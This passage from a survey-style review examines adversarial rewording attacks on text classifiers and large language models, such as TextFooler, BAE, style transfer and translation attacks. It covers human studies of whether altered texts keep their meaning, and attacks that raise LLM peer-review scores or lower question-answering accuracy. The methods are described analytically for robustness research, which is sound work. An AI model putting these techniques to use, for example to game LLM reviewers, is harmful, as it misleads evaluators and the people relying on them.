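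StyleAdv sets no minimum similarity, so the closest rewrite may still be very different from the original. In one Bible-style rewrite, "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" became "a mighty work of the lord, with a mighty work of power and truth". Qi and colleagues think that such rewrites preserve the meaning well, though the original doesn't mention a lord. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change the correct label. Qi and colleagues' annotators found that only 49.5% of 200 successful film-review examples kept their sentiment.

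The same annotators gave the syntax attack 43%, whereas Iyyer and colleagues had reported 77.1% on similar sentences. Part of this gap may be due to the difference in the attacked models. BERT is harder to fool than an LSTM, so a larger share of the sentences that seem to fool it may actually have changed in sentiment.

All three approaches have a result on sentences from film reviews:

| Attack | Victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Check on meaning |
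|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax templates (2018) | LSTM | 83.1% | 41% to 48% | Word overlap at least 0.5, vector similarity at least 0.7 |
| Back-translated paraphrases (2018) | fastText, a simple word-based classifier | 77.9% | About 58% | Probability ratio at least 0.0008, then human raters |
| Style transfer (2021) | BERT | 91.7% | 7.8% | No threshold, closest misleading rewrite chosen |

The attacked models, datasets and number of attempts differ, so the attacks can't be ranked from the table. But accuracy falls more when the checks are looser, as it did with word substitutions.

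### Why edit distance no longer works

Edit distance counts a moved clause as a long deletion plus a long insertion, even if every word is kept. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, the automatic paraphrases for sentiment differed from the originals by an average of 9.0 characters, while those written by people differed by 43.3. Yet raters accepted both kinds about equally often.

The measure can also rank attacks in the wrong order. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) compares character, word and style attacks using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their BERT vectors. Character-level attacks altered under 1% of the characters and scored above 0.97, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack altered between 7% and 14% but scored above 0.98.

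Most sequence-level attacks compare representations of meaning, usually with the cosine similarity of sentence vectors or with BERTScore. The back-translation ratio also penalises unnatural wording, because a translation model gives awkward sentences a low probability. None of these scores directly measures whether a claim is still true. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a long sentence while leaving every other word unchanged, so some attackers add a model that detects contradictions.

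### When the output is also a text

A translation model has no fixed set of classes, so a changed output isn't automatically an error. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a good translation should change too. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early attack on models that turn one text into another, used a sentiment classifier to check its altered inputs. This is a weak test, since a sentence can change its subject entirely and keep its sentiment. The paper also found text-to-text models harder to attack than convolutional classifiers.

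Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, score both sides of the translation. Let $x$ be the source sentence, $\hat{x}$ the altered source and $y$ a human reference translation. The model translates $x$ as $y_M$ and $\hat{x}$ as $\hat{y}_M$. The relative loss of translation quality is

$$d_{tgt} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(y, \hat{y}_M) \geq s(y, y_M) \\ \dfrac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

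where $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if

$$s_{src}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt} > 1$$

This is the same as $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$, so the translation must lose more than the source did. A relative loss makes language pairs comparable. French is easier to translate into English than Czech is, so its scores start higher and can drop further.

For $s$, Michel and colleagues chose chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. Precision $P$ is the share of the new text's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the new text. The version they use gives more weight to recall:

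$$\mathrm{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The usual implementation averages over sequences of one to six characters. Suppose instead that it uses only pairs of characters, the reference is "film" and the new text is "films". All three pairs in "film" (fi, il, lm) occur in "films", so $R = 1$. Three of the four pairs in "films" occur in "film", so $P = 0.75$ and the score is $3.75 / 4 = 0.94$. A measure that matches only whole words would give zero.

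As an invented example, suppose an attack lowers a translation's chrF from 0.60 to 0.42. The relative decrease is $0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30$. If the altered source has a chrF of 0.85 against the original, the two values add up to 1.15 and the attack succeeds. With a source chrF of only 0.65, the sum would be 0.95 and the attack would fail, although the damage to the translation is the same.

Michel and colleagues also chose chrF because it agreed best with human ratings of similarity. For altered French sources, its correlation with those ratings was 0.586, compared with 0.440 for METEOR, which accounts for synonyms, and 0.415 for BLEU, which matches exact word sequences.

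### Three attacks on translation

The attacks replace three words per sentence, using the gradient score for word swaps described earlier. The loss is now the sum of $\log(1 - p)$ over the words of the reference translation, where $p$ is the probability of each word given the correct words before it. Raising this sum makes an error more likely at each step.

The unconstrained attack can replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour attack can use only the ten words closest to the original in the model's embedding table. The character-swap attack swaps adjacent letters in a word to produce a misspelling that isn't in the vocabulary. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with the French for "building", the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogate", and the character-swap attack changed it to "Puorquoi".

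The table gives French-to-English results on a scale of 0 to 100, so an attack succeeds on average if the sum is above 100. A word-based model treats any misspelling as an unknown word, while a subword model splits it into fragments that are in its vocabulary. The Transformer is a type of network that BERT also uses.

| Model | Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in target chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
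| Word-based LSTM | Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| Word-based LSTM | Nearest neighbour | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Word-based LSTM | Character swap | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |
| Subword Transformer | Unconstrained | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| Subword Transformer | Nearest neighbour | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| Subword Transformer | Character swap | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

The unconstrained attack damages translations most, but it damages the source about as much. Restricting it to nearest neighbours preserves slightly more of the source but reduces the damage to translations by more, so the sum of source preservation and translation damage falls. Only character swaps raised this sum above 100 for every model and language pair.

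Part of that lead comes from the metric, chrF. It compares character sequences, most of which survive when two letters are swapped, so it favours misspellings over synonyms. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this. With METEOR, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved the source better than character swaps did in Czech and German, though not in French. chrF's correlation with human ratings was also much weaker for character swaps (0.383) than for nearest neighbours (0.606).

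In one of their own examples, the model translated "C'était en Juillet 1969" as "This was in July 1969". After two letter swaps in the source, it produced "This is. in 1969.", which omits the month. The criterion still counts this attack as a failure, with a relative decrease of zero, because the reference begins "This is" and the broken output happens to match it there. The source score was only 54, although a French reader would easily understand the sentence despite the two typos.

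### Word-level and sequence-level attacks on the same victim

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same sentiment classifiers under the same constraints. For the sequence-level attack, they fine-tuned a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A paraphrase earns more reward the more it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class, but earns none if it breaks a constraint. The constraints include a sentence-vector similarity of at least 0.8, a contradiction probability below 0.2 and a check that the sentence is acceptable English. A penalty also keeps the model close to the original paraphraser.

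The attacker generates 48 paraphrases per text and succeeds if any of them misleads the victim and meets the constraints.

| Attack | Success on film reviews | Queries | Success on financial news | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before fine-tuning | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Most expensive word-level search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
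| Paraphraser after fine-tuning | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

(The running text of Roth and colleagues gives 61.9% and 82.0% for the fine-tuned paraphraser, but two of their tables agree on the higher figures.)

The fine-tuned paraphraser nearly matches the word-level search that makes the most queries, while making only a small fraction as many. However, the count of 48 excludes the many queries made during training, so the paraphraser uses fewer queries overall only if it attacks many texts. Training was also unstable, and the table shows the best runs. The low figures before fine-tuning suggest that ordinary paraphrases seldom mislead these classifiers and that most of the damage comes from optimising against the victim model.

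That optimisation loses some of the meaning. In a small human evaluation on financial news, all of the paraphraser's successful examples kept their correct label before fine-tuning, compared with 59% after fine-tuning and 50% for the word-level search that used the most queries. If those rates held for every text, the attacks would succeed while preserving the label on about 11%, 52% and 46% of texts, respectively. The fine-tuned paraphraser's advantage over the word-level search is therefore small in keeping the label, and much larger in queries.

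The paraphraser's outputs tend to read better than BAE's. Asked to alter "What do the Japanese call Japan?", BAE produced "What do the Japanese mean Japan?" and the paraphraser produced "How do the Japanese call Japan?". But a fluent paraphrase can still change the correct label. The model attacked in that test classifies questions by the type of answer they need, and the paraphraser turned "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?". Roth and colleagues consider this close to the original, though a question about a place has arguably become a question about a method.

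### Language models as attackers

Current large language models can write adversarial paraphrases from instructions alone, so no separate attack model has to be trained. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three such models and a group of people rewrite statements to change a classifier's prediction, with up to ten attempts per statement. The models' prompts include their earlier attempts and the classifier's responses. The models also rewrite statements once without an adversarial goal, which separates the effect of ordinary rewording from the effect of deliberate search. The same approach works beyond classification. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), paraphrased abstracts raise the scores that language models give to papers.

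These attackers can rewrite a text freely, so preserving its meaning depends more on the checks applied to each rewrite. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) counts a rewrite as valid only if it passes a similarity threshold, leaves the core assertion unchanged, reads as coherent text and causes a misclassification. The assertion check is a yes-or-no test meant to catch changes that similarity scores miss, such as a rewrite that reverses a claim in almost the same words.

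*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks a different kind of model, large language models that classify a text from an instruction, with no fine-tuning on labelled examples. Words that were rare in BERT's fine-tuning data helped to explain TextFooler's success against it, but an attacker can't exploit such words when the model wasn't fine-tuned for the task.

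## Whether the perturbed texts keep their meaning

TextFooler's developers asked people to check its altered texts and concluded that most kept their label and meaning. Other researchers asked their judges more precise questions and got much less favourable answers. This disagreement affects how much of the reported accuracy loss counts as real error.

### The evidence from TextFooler's developers

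Jin and colleagues took 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI, shuffled them with their originals, and asked two native English speakers to label each one. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also compared each altered text with its original, scoring it 1 if similar, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if dissimilar. The scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. On a five-point scale for grammar, the altered MR sentences scored 4.01 and the originals 4.22.

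The MR result doesn't directly concern BERT, because the attack had altered those sentences to fool an LSTM. To fool BERT, the attack had to change slightly more of the words, 16.7% compared with 14.9% for the LSTM. In one of the failures Jin and colleagues describe, the attack replaced "shows" with a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, producing "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

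Small panels of judges were normal at the time. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists three judges for BAE, three for BERT-Attack and six for PWWS.

### Asking directly about meaning

Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful texts for every combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues propose that a valid text should average at least 4 ("agree").

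TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. These scores reflect changes in meaning such as TextFooler's rewrite of "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" as "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, which the new wording justifies.

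A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of the texts TextFooler changed and 32% of those the genetic attack changed. Many were errors that people rarely make. The wrong verb form after "to", as in "want to knew", occurred twice in 3,115 originals and 123 times in the altered versions.

### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that match human judgement. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. TextFooler's minimum is 0.5. With the new word threshold in place, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 texts at each. They chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the meaning had survived. (TextFooler's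 sentence threshold of 0.878 applies to a different encoder, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's greedy search but applies the new thresholds and rejects any text in which the grammar checker finds new errors.

| Test set | Mean rating, TextFooler | Mean rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
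| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI, entailment in several genres | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall in TextFooler's success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the success rate rose from 5.3% to 74.6% on Yelp and from 13.9% to 87.1% on IMDB. Removing only the sentence threshold raised the rate to 22.9% on Yelp and 45.0% on IMDB, and removing only the grammar check raised it by about one point or less. TextFooler's high success rate therefore depends mostly on substitutes that people don't accept as synonyms.

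Ten MR sentences that Morris and colleagues picked at random show the effect. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them, and TFAdjusted fooled it on one. In that sentence, about a film with "some clever bits", TextFooler replaced "bits" with "smithereens" and TFAdjusted replaced it with "traits".

TFAdjusted's thresholds are only a rough filter. Workers could have rejected some individual texts even though the average rating was about 4. The thresholds also exclude some good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found swaps with lower similarity scores that their workers accepted.

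### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked about single words instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed workers 100 swaps, each highlighted in a short stretch of the surrounding text. Five workers rated each swap from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning. Ten workers rated another 100 swaps per attack as word pairs without any surrounding text.

| Attack | Mean rating, bare pair | Mean rating, in context | Share above 5, in context |
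|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". PWWS's rating drops by more than a point when workers see the context, probably because its synonyms often fit the wrong sense of the word. BAE has the lowest ratings even though its sentence-similarity threshold is the strictest of the four, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that a swap is acceptable.

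Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable. Let $p(i)$ be the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, and let $q$ be the share of single swaps that workers accept. The estimated share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^i$$

where $N$ is the largest number of changes. For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$. A text with one change then has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is $0.24^2$, or about 6%, and with three it is $0.24^3$, or about 1.4%.

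Almost all of the total therefore comes from texts with very few changes, which are uncommon. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the AG News training set, only 11% of the successful texts differed from the original by one or two words. Even if all of those had one change and all the others had three, the formula would give $0.11 \times 0.24 + 0.89 \times 0.014$, or just under 4%. On short Yelp reviews, where 26% of the texts had one or two changes, the same calculation gives about 7%.

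Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks are invalid. They estimate the valid share at around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

### Whether the swaps are independent

The formula assumes that every swap in a text has the same chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues say this is false but argue that it makes them overestimate how often a text is acceptable. One reason they give is that the last swap tends to be milder than the rest, because every attack except PWWS chooses the most similar text among those that change the prediction. The last swap is then more likely to be acceptable, and unequal chances have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average. For example, 12% and 36% average 24%, but their product is 4.3%, while 24% times 24% is 5.8%.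 Hauser and colleagues also expect readers to be less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone. They didn't measure either effect.

Another dependence has the opposite effect. Some texts probably offer good synonyms for most of their important words, while others offer hardly any. Suppose, for example, that 80% of swaps are acceptable in three out of ten texts and none are in the other seven. The average is still 24%, but with three swaps per text, the share of valid texts is $0.3 \times 0.8^3$, or about 15%, which is eleven times what the formula gives.

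In the extreme case where all the acceptable swaps fall in the same texts, the share of valid texts would equal $q$, 24% for TextFooler and 3% for BAE, however many words the attack changed. This assumes that swaps are equally good in texts with few and many changes. So the claim that most of these attacks are invalid holds without assuming independence, but the figure of 96% for TextFooler does not. With only 100 rated swaps, the true value of $q$ for TextFooler could plausibly lie between 17% and 33%.

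The definition is also strict. A long review with one poor swap out of eight counts as invalid, even if a reader would form the same opinion of the restaurant.

### Whether readers still see the right label

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the weaker requirement, that readers give the altered text its original label. They ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, MR and Yelp. They asked 378 people, including native speakers and people with limited English, to label a mix of original and altered texts as positive or negative. No participant saw two versions of the same text at this stage.

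Participants correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.1% in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the error. If the attacks reversed the sentiment of some texts, and people read those as reliably as the originals, the attacks must have reversed about 22% of the altered texts. If the attacks instead made some texts so unclear that people had to guess, they must have done this to about 44%.

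In a later part of the questionnaire, participants saw altered texts next to their originals and said whether the meaning was preserved. The options were "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) and "yes" (4).

| Texts | Correct label | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | Suspected of computer alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | Not applicable | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
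| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

People labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, but rated their meaning as only partly preserved. They labelled BAE's texts correctly only slightly more often than chance. So many of the model "errors" that BAE causes on sentiment tasks are probably reasonable readings of texts whose sentiment has changed.

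### What makes a text look altered

Phishing emails and fake reviews need to look unaltered because they have to convince a person as well as get past a filter. Morris and colleagues asked workers whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered. The workers suspected 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals. Their accuracy across altered and original sentences was 69.2%. With TFAdjusted's sentences, it fell to 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts.

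These figures come from yes-or-no questions. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras instead used a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). Raters scored original MR sentences and versions altered by TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and a character-level attack that introduces typos. The average was 2.42 for altered sentences and 2.05 for originals, so raters leaned towards a human author for both.

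The share of sentences rated suspicious depends on which scores count as suspicion. If only the two highest scores count, raters suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. If every score except the lowest counts, they suspected 71% of the altered sentences and 61% of the originals. The gap is about ten points either way, far smaller than the gap of almost 40 points in the two yes-or-no studies. Tonni and colleagues also told a separate group of raters that most of the sentences were altered. This raised the average score for altered sentences to 2.64, and it raised the average for originals even more, to 2.42.

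Unclear wording is one source of suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear" and 25.5% of those they found "very clear". Changing a larger share of the words also made a text more suspicious, but had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label.

The evidence on grammar is harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%). This may be a coding mistake. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that the person saw no errors. If the table lists the raw answers, people were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors, which is much less surprising.

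Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed workers TextFooler's texts next to the originals, with the altered words in colour, and asked them to rate how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94 for MR and 2.82 for Trustpilot customer reviews. In the Trustpilot reviews, they also examined three kinds of odd edit: changed names (such as "the us and china" becoming "the us and porcelain"), mismatched word forms and foreign words. Only changed names had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, with an average of 3.12, and all three kinds together explained less than 1% of the variation.

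They then reran the attack on the 449 worst-rated reviews with rules against all three kinds of edit, and 247 of the new versions got a better rating. Some of that gain would have appeared anyway, because most of the original ratings came from a single worker, and a second worker will often give a higher rating to reviews that were selected for their low ratings.

### Why the studies disagree

All five teams that evaluated TextFooler asked about similarity or meaning. The last column of this table shows each average converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

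| Study | What judges rated | Average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the sentence is similar to the original (MR) | 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the highlighted changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.57 |
| Tonni and colleagues | How close the text is to the original (MR) | 2.94 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 is best | 0.52 |
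| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the text preserves the original's meaning | 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted swap preserves the meaning | 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.41 |

The scales and texts differ, so small gaps in the last column mean little. But Jin and colleagues' score is far above the others, and the wording of their question probably explains much of the difference. According to Morris and colleagues, people tend to call two sentences similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Highlighting the changes makes them harder to overlook. Hauser and colleagues found that even a question about meaning can produce wrong answers. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The researchers added an explanation and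 used test questions of this kind to screen the workers who rated word pairs without a surrounding sentence.

Jin and colleagues' label agreement of 92% needs a different explanation, since Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that most of TextFooler's texts keep their label. A text can keep its label without keeping its meaning. In one film review from the first of the two 2025 papers, TextFooler changed "a solid cast, noteworthy characters" to "a dependable cast, prodigious roles", which says something different about the film but is still praise. A review usually expresses its sentiment several times, so it can lose much of its detail before a reader picks the wrong label. An entailment label can depend on a single word, which may be why the agreement was lower on SNLI.

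The closeness ratings also partly test Hauser and colleagues' estimate that 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid. Workers who compared whole MR sentences with their originals rated 17% as "very close" and another 25% one step below that. Closeness is a looser criterion than preserved meaning, and most of these sentences had only one rater. Still, the ratings suggest that multiplying the probabilities for single words underestimates how many whole texts keep their meaning.

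### How much of the accuracy loss remains

The table below estimates BERT's accuracy under TFAdjusted as $A' = A(1-s)$, where $A$ is the clean accuracy that Jin and colleagues report and $s$ is TFAdjusted's success rate.

| Test set | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After TFAdjusted (calculated) | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 78.3% | 16% |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 91.9% | 6% |
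| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 76.9% | 12% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 83.0% | 8% |

Under this filter, BERT loses between 5 and 13 points of accuracy, compared with 75 to 90 under the original attack. The loss is larger with somewhat looser thresholds. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with a minimum word similarity of 0.7 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9, both measured against the original text. The attack succeeded on 11.6% of AG News items and 25.2% of short Yelp reviews, for losses of about 11 and 25 points. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 reduced the losses to about 7 and 11 points. They didn't ask people to rate the texts that passed these filters, so it isn't clear how many are valid.

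The remaining losses are still a weakness in the model and include errors like the one caused by changing "film" to "films". They are also specific to word substitution. Morris and colleagues do not establish how well BERT would handle paraphrases that meet equally strict requirements.

For someone who needs only the correct sentiment label, the filtered figures understate the model's failures. People identify the sentiment of TextFooler's clumsy reviews almost as well as that of the originals, so most of the accuracy BERT loses on them is a real failure at the task. This argument doesn't apply to BAE, because people often can't identify the correct label for its texts either.

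## How much large language models lose and what ordinary fine-tuning changes

Large language models also lose accuracy when an attacker rewords their input, but the published losses range from under one percentage point to about 80. The largest losses occur when the attacker searches for rewordings that fool the model itself. Texts altered to fool a smaller model and then reused on a large one reduce accuracy much less.

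### Fine-tuned models under a white-box attack

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned 13 open models and attacked each separately. Five were versions of T5, a Google model that handles every task by turning one text into another. The other eight were Meta's OPT and Llama models, which generate text one word fragment at a time. The attack extends Meng and Wattenhofer's gradient-based method and discards substitute words whose vectors are too far from the original word's.

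Besides IMDB and AG News, the tests include SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases) and DBpedia (sorting encyclopedia entries by topic). Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Test set | T5, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion | Llama, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.5% → 32.6% | 94.3% → 80.2% | 94.7% → 82.4% |
| SST-2 | 95.0% → 15.6% | 96.6% → 78.7% | 96.3% → 81.2% |
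| MRPC | 85.8% → 10.7% | 92.5% → 81.8% | 92.0% → 81.1% |
| AG News | 91.9% → 72.7% | 94.6% → 77.5% | 93.4% → 76.9% |
| DBpedia | 99.1% → 86.1% | 99.2% → 79.1% | 99.2% → 72.9% |

The Llama model lost between 11 and 26 points, far less than the 77 points BERT lost to TextFooler on IMDB. The comparison is only rough because the attacks differ.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models like OPT and Llama are more robust than T5. The results on the two-class tasks fit this conclusion, but on DBpedia T5 lost only half as much accuracy as Llama. The attack also changed many more words for T5. On SST-2, it replaced 20% of the words for T5, compared with 7% for OPT and 9% for Llama. A sentence is less likely to keep its meaning when more of its words are replaced, so some of the extra answers counted as errors for T5 may be correct for the changed text.

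### Prompted models that answer questions

Most people use large language models by writing an instruction, without fine-tuning them. In *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models used this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on altered questions. They designed the attack for systems that rewrite a user's prompt before answering it, but their main results give the models' accuracy on the altered questions.

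The attack splits a question into clauses, hides verbs and plural nouns, and has BERT rank words for each gap. At the end of each clause, it compares the altered text so far with the same part of the original. If the similarity is below 0.80, the attack moves up BERT's ranking to get closer to the original, and if the similarity is above 0.80, it moves down to get further away. This makes 0.80 a target as well as a lower limit. The published rule for choosing words depends only on this similarity and not on the victim model's answers, so the attack is less closely fitted to its victim than TextFooler.

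In one example, a hotel worker needs 10 ml of bubble bath for each guest, and the hotel has 13 rooms for couples and 14 single rooms. The attack changed "works" to "is employed" and "single rooms" to "single accommodations". The correct answer is still 400 ml, for 40 guests.

The table covers five of the nine models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, SQuAD of questions about a supplied passage, and StrategyQA of questions that require several unstated facts.

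| Model | GSM8K | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% → 15.0% | 54.5% → 43.5% | 55.3% → 43.5% |
| GPT-4 | 27.5% → 2.5% | 51.8% → 32.4% | 57.3% → 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion weights | 47.5% → 5.0% | 47.8% → 27.3% | 47.3% → 35.7% |
| Gemma-2, 27 billion | 70.0% → 10.0% | 44.2% → 37.8% | 64.0% → 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 22.5% → 5.0% | 30.8% → 30.4% | 55.7% → 44.4% |

The dramatic mathematics results are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues told the models to give the number without any intermediate steps, which is a severe handicap on problems that need several steps and explains the low clean accuracy. The paper also reports using 1,000 questions per dataset, but every GSM8K score in its main results is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that there were only 40. If so, the 91% attack success rate against GPT-4 would mean that the attack changed 10 of 11 correct answers.

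Other results in the paper suggest a lot of random variation. One small Llama model's clean GSM8K accuracy ranges from 25% to 55% across runs that should differ only in the attack's settings. Lowering the similarity target from 0.8 to 0.3 reduced the success rate against GPT-4 from 91% to 55%, although a looser limit should make an attack easier. The losses on SQuAD and StrategyQA, between 0 and 21 points for these five models, are probably a better guide.

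### Prompted models that score papers

Some attackers try to make a model give a higher score rather than misclassify a text. *Breaking the Reviewer* tests such attacks on four language models acting as peer reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1. Each model gives a paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity, and the attacker tries to raise their sum.

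A whole paper is too long to search, so the attacker first has the model review the unaltered paper, then edits only the passages whose wording reappears in the review. For word-level attacks, the attacker considers the 50 most important words and up to 15 substitutes for each. The attacker submits the edited versions to the same model and keeps the one with the highest total score. An attack counts as successful if the total rises by at least one point.

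On 523 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the success rate was between 71% and 92%, depending on the model and the attack. The total rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points per score. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Attack | Characters changed, in edited sentences | BERTScore | Success rate | Average rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 0.9% | 0.98 | 90% | 4.4 |
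| PuncAttack (stray punctuation) | 0.7% | 0.97 | 87% | 4.1 |
| TextFooler | 7.6% | 0.99 | 92% | 4.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 13.6% | 0.98 | 89% | 4.7 |
| StyleAdv (Bible style) | 131% | 0.86 | 92% | 4.7 |

The StyleAdv rate exceeds 100% because a rewrite can delete and insert more characters than the average length of the two sentences. The edit rates and similarity scores leave out unedited sentences, so they don't measure how much of the whole paper changed. Despite BERT-Attack's high average score, one of its edits turned "implicit relation discovery" into "explicit relation discovery".

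Oddly, the choice of attack makes little difference. A stray punctuation mark raises the total almost as much as rewriting sentences in the style of the Bible. Chance may partly explain this. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which lets their scores for the same paper vary from run to run. An attacker who tries dozens of versions and keeps the best total will often see a rise of one point even if the edits have no effect.

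The paper's significance test doesn't rule this out, because it compares a score picked for being high with a single score for the original. Scoring the original just as many times and keeping its best total would show how much of the rise comes from the edits.

### The newest models with results

Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-5-chat and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, both from 2025, on questions about a supplied passage. On one dataset, rewording the questions lowered Gemini's accuracy from 100% to 76%. The test had just 100 examples, but the researchers counted only rewordings that passed the two-way entailment test. They also found GPT-5-chat vulnerable.

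Comparable tests on models released in 2026 are hard to find. Results for older models vary too much between models and tasks to give even a rough estimate for newer ones.

### Texts that fooled a smaller model

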